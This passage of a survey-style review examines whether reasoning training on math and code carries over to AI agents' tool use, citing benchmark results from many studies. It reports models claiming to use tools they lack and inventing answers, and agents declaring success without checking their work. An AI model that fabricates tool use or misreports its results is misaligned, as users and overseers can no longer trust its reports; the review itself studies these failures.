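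Adding code to the math training data removed the harm to coding. When Li and colleagues trained the base model on both, its coding average rose to 75.1%, slightly above the 74.0% it reached with code alone, and it kept nearly all of the gain in math. A developer who wants both skills therefore has little reason to rely on transfer from one to the other.

### Math with a code interpreter

In all of the experiments so far, the model practised by writing text. Tool-integrated reasoning still trains the model on math, but lets it run short programs as it works. The model therefore practises acting as well as reasoning, and learns when a calculation is worth handing to a program, how to format the request, and what to do if the program crashes.

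Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters in this way. The models could use a Python interpreter for up to five turns per problem at first, and later for up to ten. The reward had two parts, one for a correct answer and one for a correctly formatted tool call. The researchers then tested the models on science questions (GPQA), questions that require theorems (TheoremQA), and WebInstruct, which covers subjects from physics to philosophy. The average scores on these three tests were:

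| Model | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, no tool | 44.7 | 51.8 |
| Instruction-tuned, with the tool | 38.7 | 46.6 |
| After math RL with the tool | 53.2 | 62.0 |

Giving a model a tool it had not practised with lowered its score. With the tool, the smaller model scored 14.5 points higher after math RL than before it, but six of those points only made up for the initial drop from adding the tool. The gains extended to subjects far from math. On WebInstruct, Chen and colleagues report accuracies of 82.3% in physics, 80.8% in biology, 79.2% in business and 80.8% in philosophy.

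They conclude that the model learned ways of using the tool that don't depend on the subject. Their ablations, in which they removed one part of the method at a time, support this. Without the two-part reward, the smaller model still reached 37.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 3.2% for the instruction-tuned model without a tool. But it gained almost nothing outside math, scoring 60.2% on WebInstruct compared with the instruction-tuned model's 60.4%. With the full reward, it reached 73.6% on WebInstruct, so the improvement outside math depended heavily on how the training taught the model to use the tool.

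The experiment has several weaknesses. Chen and colleagues trained their model from a base version but compared it with the instruction-tuned version, whose scores look low. They report 51.9% on MATH500 for the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, while Huan and colleagues measured 72.8%. The main results also include no model given the same math RL without a tool, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from practising with the interpreter and how much from practising math. All of the tests are question answering. Using Python to solve a chemistry problem is closer to agentic work than solving it in text, but it is still very different from repairing an unfamiliar codebase.

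*rStar2-Agent* (2025) comes closer to an agent benchmark by testing function calling. Its developers first fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on general instructions and 165,000 examples of function calls, leaving out long reasoning. They then applied RL on 42,000 math problems with a Python tool, rewarding only the final answer. The model's score rose from 3.3% to 80.6% on AIME 2024 and from 42.1% to 60.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, although the RL included no science problems. But its score on version 3 of BFCL, the function-calling test, fell from 63.1% to 60.8%.

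The model gained 77 points in competition math but did not improve at function calling, even though it had made tool calls throughout RL. One explanation is that it practised with a single tool, while BFCL involves many unfamiliar functions. The prompts may also have contributed, because the model used its math-training template on GPQA but the benchmark's default template on BFCL. Mistral also found no gain in function calling, which held steady after text-only math and code RL.

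### Math problems inside a web page

Amazon's *Portable Reasoning* extends the idea of practising math through an interface by putting academic tests inside web pages. The model had to read the question, click on a box, type its answer and submit it. It solved most of the school-level problems in GSM8K when they were given as plain text, but far fewer on the web page. There, it often described the input box and wrote that it was going to type an answer, without doing any of the math.

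The researchers then applied RL in this setting to a few thousand problems from the MATH dataset, rewarding the model only for submitting the correct answer. After about one pass through the problems, most of the gap between the model's text and web page scores had closed. Scores also rose on an interactive version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge in subjects such as history, law and medicine.

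The model probably already knew much of what the MMLU questions required, since algebra problems are unlikely to have taught it law, and had learned to keep reasoning while it operated a page. The kind of interaction stayed much the same when the questions changed, so this is transfer between subjects within one type of interface. It doesn't show that text-only math would have had the same effect. The original model could already do the math but failed on the web page, which suggests that it would not.

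Amazon later expanded the training to include programming, charts and tables, and used it to prepare agents for RL on full web tasks. It reports that the resulting agents checked pages more carefully and consistently outperformed agents trained by SFT alone. But it gives no scores, and these results don't isolate the effect of math because the training also covered other subjects.

### Knowing the task and working the interface

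Neither the Amazon experiments nor the code interpreter experiments show whether practice with the interface would have been enough on its own. Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Learning What vs. Learning How*, though without math training. They separate "task competence", knowing how to solve a problem, from "interface competence", being able to carry out the solution through a particular scaffold.

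They taught the task by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on a larger model's successful runs in scaffolds other than the test scaffold. They taught the interface through exercises in the test scaffold, with instructions that spelled out every step. One exercise was to list the files in a folder, take the first name on the list, and create a new file with that name in its title. The model had to make real tool calls and read the results, but it didn't have to work out what to do.

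On the multi-turn part of BFCL, the model scored 8.5% after learning only the task, 32.5% after practising only the interface, and 58.8% after both. Each kind of training raised the score much more when the model also had the other.

This helps explain the math experiments. If text-only math works like the task training here, a developer who tests a math-trained base model in an unfamiliar scaffold might find no benefit, even though the same training would help a model that could already use the scaffold. Training on math with a tool also provides practice in using an interface, but only that one interface.

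### The missing experiment

Very few research preprints appear to report training a model on math or contest programming alone and then testing it on SWE-bench, τ²-bench or Terminal-Bench. The function-calling result from *rStar2-Agent* is one of the closest, but its model had already seen many function calls, and BFCL requires much less exploration and recovery than repairing software does. Researchers do run this kind of test after training on agent tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), for example, the trained model solved 35 more tasks on SWE-bench Pro and 13 more on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

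A good version of this experiment for math would compare at least four copies of one model: one with no extra training, one trained on math in text, one trained on simple tasks in the agent's scaffold, and one trained on both. If math training helped only the copy also trained in the scaffold, the problem would lie in using the improved reasoning through the interface. If it helped neither, the reasoning itself probably wouldn't have carried over. Before the math training began, the researchers would also have to check that every copy could state its answers and tool calls in the required form. Otherwise they could mistake better formatting for better planning, as may have happened with ACPBench.

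## Can reasoning training make a model worse at using tools?

Reasoning training can make a model worse at using tools. Researchers have reported reasoning models that invent tools, stop calling a tool they have, or keep thinking when they should act. The causes include distillation on examples without tool calls, RL that changes a model's habits, and long thinking during the task. Adding tool data largely repairs the damage from distillation. It can also repair the damage from RL, although the kind of data matters a lot. Its effect on problems caused by long thinking is less certain.

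### Distillation without tool examples

Small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 have the lowest tool-use scores. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning other companies' open models on the single-turn examples it had used for R1's second round of SFT, with no RL afterwards.

In Alibaba's tests on version 3 of BFCL, DeepSeek's distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 14.0%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, scored 47.8%. Distillation may not explain the whole gap, because the two models were built from different versions of Qwen2.5. DeepSeek started from one that Alibaba had specialised for math, while the chat model came from the general version and was trained extensively to follow instructions.

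The 32-billion-parameter distilled model did much better, scoring 53.5% on BFCL. But QwQ-32B, Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size, scored 66.4% and also led on AIME 2024, 79.5% to 72.6%. A model can therefore be very good at competition math and still call functions reasonably well.

A fairer comparison comes from Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *D-CORE*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on worked examples of tool use, then compared them with DeepSeek's distilled versions of the same two models:

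| Model and examples | BFCL v3 | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-R1's examples | 27.8 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tool-use examples | 63.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DeepSeek-R1's examples | 47.9 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, tool-use examples | 70.5 | 41.5 |

The tool-use examples also contained long reasoning, written by the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. So DeepSeek's distilled models probably did poorly because their training examples lacked tool use, not because of the reasoning. The size of the difference is less certain, because some of the new examples came from public function-calling datasets, which resemble the test.

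### Calling tools that don't exist

Tool hallucination means making up a tool or using one that doesn't suit the request. Yin, Sha and colleagues measured it in *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) by choosing 296 tools, writing two requests for each that a model could answer only by using that tool, and then withholding the tool. In the no-tool test, the user might ask the model to find a restaurant's address with a named tool that isn't available. In the wrong-tool test, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

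DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses. A model passed if it said that it lacked the right tool, and failed if it claimed to use a missing tool, used the irrelevant one, or answered the question directly. One model claimed to have used the missing tool and gave the restaurant's address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". Because direct answers counted as failures, the failures also include ordinary made-up facts from models that never falsely claimed to have a tool.

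Yin and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on synthetic tool-use tasks, having it think before each call. Its reward on held-out tasks of the same kind rose from 0.22 to 0.45, and its score on the multi-turn part of BFCL rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. But it hallucinated much more often when it had no suitable tool, with the rate rising from 34.8% to 90.2% in the no-tool test and from 54.7% to 100% in the wrong-tool test. Its general instruction following barely changed, with its IFEval score falling from 62.4% to 59.8%.

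Every task in this training came with the tools needed to solve it, so the model had no practice in declining and may have learned to act as if a suitable tool is always available.

That explanation doesn't apply to the next experiment, in which the researchers trained the same model only on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. Hallucination rates on both tests rose again as the model's math improved. This is the most direct evidence that math RL alone can damage part of a model's tool use. One plausible reason is that math RL never rewards a model for admitting it can't solve a problem. But the result comes from one small model that already failed the no-tool test about a third of the time.

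Yin and colleagues looked for a cause by comparing this model's internal activations with the original model's, using centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. After math RL, similarity stayed above 0.9 on math problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on tool requests. This fits the idea that math training disturbs skills it doesn't exercise. However, the model trained on tool tasks seems to have drifted less, with a similarity of about 0.86 in the early layers, and it still hallucinated in 90% of no-tool cases. The amount of drift is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will hallucinate.

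Yin and colleagues also repeated the tool training without the thinking step. Hallucination then rose only to 41.4% in the no-tool test and 63.6% in the wrong-tool test. They conclude that the increase is associated more with the reasoning than with the RL. But the version without thinking also learned much less. Its reward rose by 0.06, compared with 0.23 with thinking, so part of the difference in hallucination may reflect how much each model changed.

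The pattern held in eight pairs of existing models. The table shows hallucination rates in percent:

| Models compared | No tool, without reasoning | No tool, with reasoning | Wrong tool, without reasoning | Wrong tool, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 4.1 | 5.4 | 36.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.1 | 8.8 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, Instruct and Thinking | 3.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 | 32.1 |
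| Qwen3-235B, Instruct and Thinking | 3.7 | 6.1 | 23.3 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 10.8 | 17.6 | 33.8 | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2, Instruct and Thinking | 1.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its R1-distilled counterpart | 34.8 | 74.3 | 54.7 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and its R1-distilled counterpart | 62.5 | 96.3 | 99.7 | 100 |

The reasoning version did worse every time, but some differences are tiny. Qwen3-8B's increase in the no-tool test was four requests out of 296. The three largest models had increases of 2 to 9 points. The differences between generations are much bigger. The reasoning version of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed the no-tool test far less often than the non-reasoning version of Qwen2.5-7B. Size and the rest of a model's training evidently matter more than whether it reasons.

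### Can a model learn restraint without losing skill?

Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the model with the 90.2% hallucination rate. Telling it in the prompt not to use any tool it hadn't been given lowered the rate only to 87.5%. They also tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses so that it favours the better one. In some pairs the better response was to admit that the tool was missing, and in others it was to use an available tool correctly. DPO lowered hallucination to 55.8% in the no-tool test and 71.4% in the wrong-tool test, both still above the rates before RL. It also lowered the reward from 0.45 to 0.34, cancelling almost half of the gain from RL.

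The paper calls this trade-off unavoidable, but it tested only two remedies on one model, which isn't enough to show that. It applied both remedies after RL had formed the habit, and did not try adding unsolvable requests to the RL training itself.

Xu and colleagues provide a counterexample. They trained Qwen3-8B, using SFT and then RL, on tool tasks that included requests for which no tool was suitable. Its accuracy at recognising such requests on BFCL rose from 79.1% to 89.4%, and its multi-turn score rose from 33.0% to 63.8%. It used suitable tools as often as before, scoring 77.8% on that part of the test both times, although that part appears to have only 18 questions, so a moderate change could go undetected. The training improved both multi-turn tool use and recognition of when no tool fits, which suggests that the trade-off depends on the data.

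### Models that stop calling tools

A reasoning model can also use tools too little. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking a code interpreter and trained it with RL. The model was already good at AIME problems but hardly ever used the interpreter. As training continued, its average number of tool calls fell to zero.

GRPO can produce this drift without any explicit penalty for calling tools. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem. It uses the interpreter in four attempts and gets two right, and doesn't use it in the other 12 and gets nine right. The attempts with the interpreter have an average advantage of about −0.40, and those without it about +0.13. The update therefore makes tool calls less likely, even though half of the attempts that used the interpreter were correct. After enough updates, the model rarely tries the tool and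 has little chance to get better at using it.

Avoiding a tool can be reasonable. If a model can solve a competition problem without running a program, running one only adds time. The researchers also note that reasoning models do call search engines when a question requires facts they lack. Avoiding a tool hurts performance when a model could do better with it but never learns to use it.

To restore tool use, the researchers fine-tuned the reasoning model on about 3,000 multi-turn examples before starting RL. The model then used the interpreter actively and did much better than it had without the examples, but it only matched a model that started RL from an ordinary chat version. The researchers think the reasoning model had to unlearn its habit of reasoning at length without tools while it learned to use the interpreter. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

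Their results with the chat version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, show that reasoning models aren't the only ones that use tools badly. It solved 63.3% of AIME 2024 without tools but only 17.9% with them. SFT on tool examples and RL with the interpreter raised its score with tools to 72.6%, modestly above its original score without them.

The quality of the training examples made a large difference. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* compares real records of a model using tools with artificial ones, made by taking a written solution and replacing some of its steps with tool calls. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 33.2% of AIME 2024 with tools after SFT on the real records, but only 4.4% after SFT on the artificial ones, which was worse than with no extra training. The researchers argue that the artificial examples show a tool call without showing why the model needed it or what to do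 if it fails.

### Does the thinking itself get in the way?

In the wrong-tool test by Yin and colleagues, turning on thinking raised Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate by about 21 points, far more than chance would explain. Qwen3-32B's rate rose by only four points, which could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues found the reverse on BFCL. With thinking on, Qwen3 models were better at recognising when none of the available functions fitted a request. They were also better at parallel calls, in which one request needs several independent function calls. The two studies may disagree because they score responses differently. On BFCL, a model passes the irrelevance test if it makes no function call, while Yin and colleagues also fail a model that answers directly. In addition, their prompt explains how to call functions but not what to do if none is suitable.

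Thinking also helps on complete tasks. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models web search, a code interpreter and a file reader, and tested them on GAIA, a set of questions that require such tools. Turning on thinking raised Qwen3-8B's score from 15.2% to 21.8% and Qwen3-32B's from 20.6% to 23.0%. The larger model's gain is only about four questions, so it could easily be chance.

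They also tried a system in which one model planned and sent small jobs to helpers that operated the tools. When only the planner thought, the GAIA score rose from 12.7% to 23.0%, and the planner needed fewer tool calls. When only the helpers thought, the GAIA score rose to 15.8%, but the score on difficult science questions fell slightly and each question took 77% longer. Long thinking seems to help much more when a model decides what to do than when it carries out a small, well-defined job.

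### Overthinking in software repair

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that too much reasoning hurts agents. They define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning instead of seeking or using feedback from the environment. They ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, the multi-turn scaffold, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate records of about 4,000 runs from 0 to 10, without telling it whether the repair had worked. Claude gave high ratings to agents that planned endlessly, issued several dependent actions without waiting for the results, or gave up or declared success without checking. Four experts also rated 20 of the runs, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

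Models that overthought more fixed fewer issues. Each extra point of overthinking was associated with a success rate about 7.9 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 15.9 points lower among other models. Cuadron and colleagues describe reasoning models' overthinking scores as nearly three times higher than those of other models, but they report averages of 3.5 for reasoning models and 2.2 for the others.

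These correlations don't show that overthinking caused the failures. Smaller models overthought more, but they would probably also repair fewer issues for other reasons. The models distilled from R1, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, averaged an overthinking score of 6.7, compared with 5.0 for ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. But some reasoning models overthought no more than comparable models without reasoning training. An early version of QwQ-32B scored 2.28 and Qwen2.5-32B scored 2.31, and the full DeepSeek-R1 overthought about as much as DeepSeek-V3.

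The results for o1 also count against the idea that long reasoning is the problem. With high reasoning effort, o1 had a slightly lower overthinking score than with low effort (2.43 compared with 2.77) and fixed more issues (29.1% compared with 21.0%). The score evidently measures neglect of feedback rather than length of reasoning.

Changing the interface had a much larger effect. When o1 used its built-in function calling instead of writing its actions as structured text, it repaired 47.7% of issues, and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. Much of what looked like poor reasoning was apparently trouble with the scaffold. On the multi-turn part of BFCL, however, built-in function calling raised o1's score only from 36% to 41%, so the interface may not explain all of the improvement on SWE-bench.

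Overthinking scores may still be useful for choosing between attempts. Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower score, which raised its success rate from 21.0% to 27.3%. Using three attempts raised it to 30.3%, which was slightly better than one attempt at high effort and cost about $200 less over the whole benchmark.

### Lazy reasoning

Xu and colleagues found a related problem in Qwen3, which was released after the overthinking study. The thinking models did well at single requests but fell far behind xLAM2, a family of models specialised in tool use, in conversations that needed several steps. On the multi-turn part of BFCL, Qwen3-8B scored 33.0% and xLAM2-8B 69.1%. At 32 billion parameters, the scores were 43.1% and 67.1%.

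To find out why, Xu and colleagues sampled 20 attempts at each BFCL request and sorted Qwen3-8B's thoughts into four types: dividing up the task, reconsidering, checking, and drawing conclusions. In multi-turn tasks, the model did a lot of reconsidering and very little dividing up of the task. They call this "lazy reasoning", although it uses many tokens, and identify it by unusually long thoughts with frequent reconsidering.

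In one airline task, a customer wanted to change a flight but didn't know the reservation number. The customer's account listed two reservations. Qwen3-8B returned repeatedly to the missing number, then transferred the customer to a human agent. After it was trained to divide up tasks, the model planned to look up both reservations and began with the first. In another task, the original model tried to convert a sum of money and set a budget in the same step. It entered a placeholder instead of waiting for the converted amount.

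Lazy reasoning appeared in 45% of Qwen3-8B's multi-turn errors, but also in some correct answers, so it doesn't always cause failure. The researchers also looked at requests that the model got right in exactly half of its attempts. On math problems, more reasoning went with more correct answers up to a point, but on multi-turn tool tasks, correct and incorrect attempts had nearly the same amount of reasoning, so the extra reasoning wasn't helping.

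To fix this, Xu and colleagues started with SFT. They gave Qwen3-8B the reference solutions to tool tasks, had it split each task into smaller ones and reason through them, and combined the results into complete examples. Training the model on 40,000 of these examples raised its multi-turn BFCL score from 33.0% to 57.5%, and further training with ordinary GRPO raised it to 67.4%. Applying GRPO to the original model without SFT lowered the score to 26.8%. The model needed examples of better reasoning before RL could reinforce it. In the final version, trained with a modified form of GRPO designed to encourage more varied reasoning, lazy reasoning accounted for only 6% of multi-turn errors.

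Specialised training can also narrow a model's abilities. On ACEBench, another test of tool use, xLAM2-8B scored 34.8%, well below the original Qwen3-8B's 65.9%. Its large lead on BFCL probably came partly from training on similar tasks. The model that Xu and colleagues trained scored 75.2% on ACEBench, so training a reasoning model on tool data doesn't have to narrow its abilities.

### When a tool returns the wrong answer

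In most of these experiments the tools worked. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how agents respond when tools fail. The study used 24 multi-turn BFCL tasks and introduced one fault in each faulty run: the tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter as if its name had changed, or returned a believable but wrong value. Across all six models, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message, but in only 58.8% of runs with a wrong value.

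The models formed three pairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. Kraishan compared 450 pairs of runs, each with one run by a reasoning model and one by its counterpart on the same task with the same fault:

| Outcome after a fault | Reasoning minus non-reasoning | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treated the result as a problem | −9.3 points | −14.3 to −5.3 |
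| Changed the next action | +10.4 points | +5.6 to +15.7 |
| Recovered | −2.4 points | −9.3 to +4.5 |

The reasoning models seemed to notice fewer problems but take more actions, and they were no better at recovering. Much of the difference in noticing problems came from Qwen3, whose thinking version flagged them 16.6 points less often than its non-thinking counterpart. The differences for Claude (6.2 points) and DeepSeek (4.0 points) are not firmly established. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote some of its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

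The measure of noticing may be unfair to reasoning models. A language model read what the agent wrote after the tool's result and judged whether it had noticed the fault, so an agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it was counted as having missed it. If reasoning models identified some faults only in their chain of thought and then tried something else, they would appear to notice less and act more, which is the pattern Kraishan found. Changing the next action also isn't always right, since the best response to a timeout is often to repeat the call.

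Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. This measure doesn't depend on what the agent says, but it is noisy: two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. The results therefore can't rule out a modest advantage or disadvantage for reasoning models, but they give some reason to doubt that extra thinking makes an agent more careful about bad data.

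Telling Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result barely changed how often it detected wrong ones, with thinking on or off. Training on more tool-use data might help, but probably only if the data includes tools that return wrong values without an error message. If every tool in the data works, the model gets no practice in checking tool output for errors.

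## What does training directly on agent tasks add?

Training on agent tasks can roughly double a reasoning model's score on the kind of task it was trained on, and it usually adds a few points on other agent tasks too. Controlled experiments have not found comparable gains from math and code training alone. But nearly all of the models in this section had already been trained on math and code, so the results mostly show what agent training adds to that earlier training, not what it could achieve on its own.

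### Agentic RL on a reasoning model

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a software agent that the company and the research group Agentica trained from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B using only RL, without example runs from a stronger agent. Alibaba had already trained Qwen3-32B with reasoning RL, and it was very good at competition math but much less impressive as a software agent. Agentica's model card, *DeepSWE-Preview*, reports that 200 steps of agentic RL raised the model's SWE-bench Verified score by about 20%. The finished agent resolved 42.2% of issues in one attempt, so if the 20% is in percentage points, as seems likely, the starting score was in the low twenties.

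The team trained the model on about 4,500 problems from R2E-Gym, which packages real software projects with automated tests. The documentation for rLLM, the team's training framework, lists R2E-Gym as a requirement. Training on these few thousand problems nearly doubled the score of a model that had already learned to reason.

Some of that gain may have come from learning the interface. Lee and colleagues found that a small model could be capable of solving a task and still fail in an unfamiliar scaffold, and Qwen3-32B may have had the same problem. The trained agent solved 71.0% of issues at least once in 16 attempts, though it did not solve all of them reliably. Sampling several attempts and selecting among them raised its score to 59%.

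DeepSWE doesn't show how much the earlier math training mattered. That training may have made agentic RL possible by giving the model enough early successes to learn from. Testing this would require running the same RL on a version of Qwen3-32B without the reasoning training.

### A strong agent without long reasoning

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Instruct the same month that DeepSWE came out. The model has a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token, and answers without a long chain of thought. Moonshot's report, *Kimi K2: Open Agentic Intelligence* (2025), explains how the company synthesized much of the model's tool-use data.

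Moonshot began with more than 3,000 real tools that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software, and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones. It then created agents with different sets of tools and gave them tasks with written success criteria. Language models played the users, a simulator returned the tools' results, and a judge model kept only the runs that met the criteria. For coding tasks, Moonshot also used real software environments, because a simulator can't reliably predict whether a program will pass its tests.

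Working as a multi-turn agent, Kimi K2 resolved 65.8% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt. It scored 66.1% on τ²-bench but only 49.5% on the AIME 2025 math competition. DeepSeek-R1-0528, released two months earlier, scored 38 points higher on AIME 2025 and 21 points lower on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench gap is only a rough guide because the companies used different scaffolds.

This is good evidence that an agent can perform well without reasoning at length before it acts. It is much weaker evidence that an agent can perform well without math training, because Moonshot's RL also included math, science and logic problems with checkable answers, and Moonshot didn't publish a version of the model trained without them.

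### Does practice at repair prepare a model to be an agent?

Yang and colleagues trained Kimi-Dev, another Moonshot model, to repair software in a simpler, agentless pipeline. They then examined whether this training helped the model learn multi-turn agent work faster.

Yang and colleagues compared four checkpoints of the same 72-billion-parameter model. The first had only general pretraining. The second had also continued pretraining on data from software projects, the third had then been trained on long examples of reasoning, and the fourth had then completed RL on agentless repair. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on varying numbers of example runs by a software agent, then tested the resulting models in SWE-agent, a multi-turn scaffold.

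The checkpoint with RL did best at almost every amount of data, and needed only a small fraction of the examples to match the best result from the checkpoint with only general pretraining. After training on about 5,000 example runs, it resolved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified. Yang and colleagues conclude that agentless training taught the model reusable skills in finding bugs, repairing code and reflecting on its work, and that the model could then adapt efficiently to multi-turn work.

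NVIDIA's similar test in Nemotron-Cascade 2 showed a gain of only about one point. Both results can be right, because NVIDIA added a short stage of repair RL to a model that had already learned from many agent runs, while Yang and colleagues compared models before they had learned to work as agents. The later Kimi-Dev checkpoints had also received far more training of every kind. Both experiments used single-turn practice on software repair, so they support transfer from writing patches to working as a software agent, which is a much smaller step than transfer from math.

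### How DeepSeek manufactured agent tasks

Real software projects are a convenient source of agent tasks because they come with tests, which few other kinds of work have. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek had an AI agent build both the tasks and the means of checking them.

The agent starts with a category, such as planning a trip, and has a command shell and a search tool. It gathers data on topics such as hotels and transport and stores it in a database. Next it writes tools for querying the database. It then proposes a simple task along with two programs, one that solves the task and one that checks a solution. The solving program may call the tools and do calculations but can't read the database directly, so an agent with the same tools could also solve the task. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises its work until the solution passes. It then makes the task harder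 in steps, adding tools where necessary.

Trip planning suits this method because a plan that satisfies many constraints is hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. It trained on these alongside about 25,000 software tasks and 50,000 search tasks.

To test whether training on the synthetic tasks generalizes, DeepSeek took its model after SFT and applied RL on these tasks alone, with thinking turned off. Scores rose substantially on τ²-bench and on two tests of MCP tool use, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. In DeepSeek's comparison, its earlier model V3.2-Exp, whose agentic RL covered only code and search, did no better on these three tests than the model with SFT alone.

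V3.2-Exp had also trained on math and competitive programming. If those subjects, together with software and search practice, were enough to make a model good with unfamiliar tools, V3.2-Exp should have come out ahead. That it didn't is some of the more direct evidence that general tool use needs its own practice. But the comparison wasn't controlled, because V3.2-Exp was a separate finished model. DeepSeek also ran the experiment in non-thinking mode, where reasoning training would be expected to help least.

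DeepSeek trained a variant called V3.2-Speciale on reasoning data only. It also relaxed the penalty on long answers and added data and a reward method for writing mathematical proofs. Speciale scored 96.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 93.1% for the standard V3.2, and reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Testing both models as agents would have shown what a model with the same pretraining loses without agent data, but DeepSeek released Speciale without support for tool calls.

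### Why software engineering gets its own stage

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, about 12 billion of which are used per token. NVIDIA trained it on much more agent data than it used for the model's smaller predecessor, Nemotron 3 Nano. The number of customer-service conversations with tool use grew from 15,588 across five domains to 279,116 across 838 domains. NVIDIA also generated 1.5 million general examples of tool use.

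Three stages of RL followed SFT. The first covered 21 environments at once, including math with and without a Python tool, contest programming, conversational tool use and terminal work. The second focused on software engineering, and the third on human preferences.

NVIDIA trained on software engineering in a separate stage because its tasks take much longer than math problems and fill far more of the model's context. Each attempt starts a container with a copy of the project, lets the agent work through many turns, and then runs the project's tests to check the result. If a batch mixed the two kinds of task, machines that finished the math would either wait or keep producing answers with an outdated version of the model. NVIDIA allowed answers to come from a version at most one step old, so the slow tasks would have delayed training. A separate stage also let it choose batch sizes and context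 limits that suited long runs.

The separate stage is therefore not evidence that math and software skills conflict. NVIDIA found that training on all the other environments together gave steady gains, while training on one at a time caused "severe regressions on other benchmarks". NVIDIA gives no figures for these regressions, but the finding suggests that a stage of pure math RL could harm an agent. Mistral saw no loss in function calling after RL on math and code, perhaps because a model that has already learned a lot about agent work has more of that skill to lose than Mistral's did.

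For some long tasks, NVIDIA also used PivotRL, a training method that needs less compute. It takes recorded runs by an expert agent, finds the turns where the model's next action is uncertain, and trains the model only on those turns. The model earns a reward if its action resembles the expert's. This splits a long task into many short ones, but the model no longer faces the consequences of its own earlier mistakes during training. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, much of the improvement from agentic RL was in recovering from mistakes.

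During the software stage, NVIDIA varied the tool formats so that the model would not depend on one scaffold. The finished model, Nemotron 3 Super, still resolved more SWE-bench issues in OpenHands (60.5%) than in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold (53.7%). On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it scored 31.0%, compared with 8.5% for Nano. However, Super has about four times as many parameters as Nano, and NVIDIA did not publish separate scores for each training stage, so it is unknown how much the agent training contributed.

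### From coding tasks to other coding tasks

If training on one kind of agent task barely helps with another, there is little reason to expect much from training on math. Several studies have measured transfer between different kinds of agent tasks. Three of them come from Surge AI, which sells training data and environments to AI laboratories. Surge built the tasks it tested and has an interest in showing that they work.

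*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* reports the largest gains. Surge's researchers applied RL to Kimi K2.7 Code, a Moonshot model that was already a strong coding agent, using 1,700 tasks written by experts. Of these, 1,000 asked for a change to a real software project and 700 asked for some result in a terminal. The researchers then ran six outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Gain | p-value |
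|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 | 0.055 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 | 0.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 | 0.010 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 | 0.089 |

The DeepSWE benchmark is unrelated to the agent of the same name. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the training had no effect. Some of the individual gains are uncertain. For example, the 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon, which requires building complete software systems, is a difference of four tasks. But the overall improvement is hard to attribute to chance. The average gain across the benchmarks is 7.0 points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 11.0), counting Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 as one benchmark because they share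 most of their tasks.

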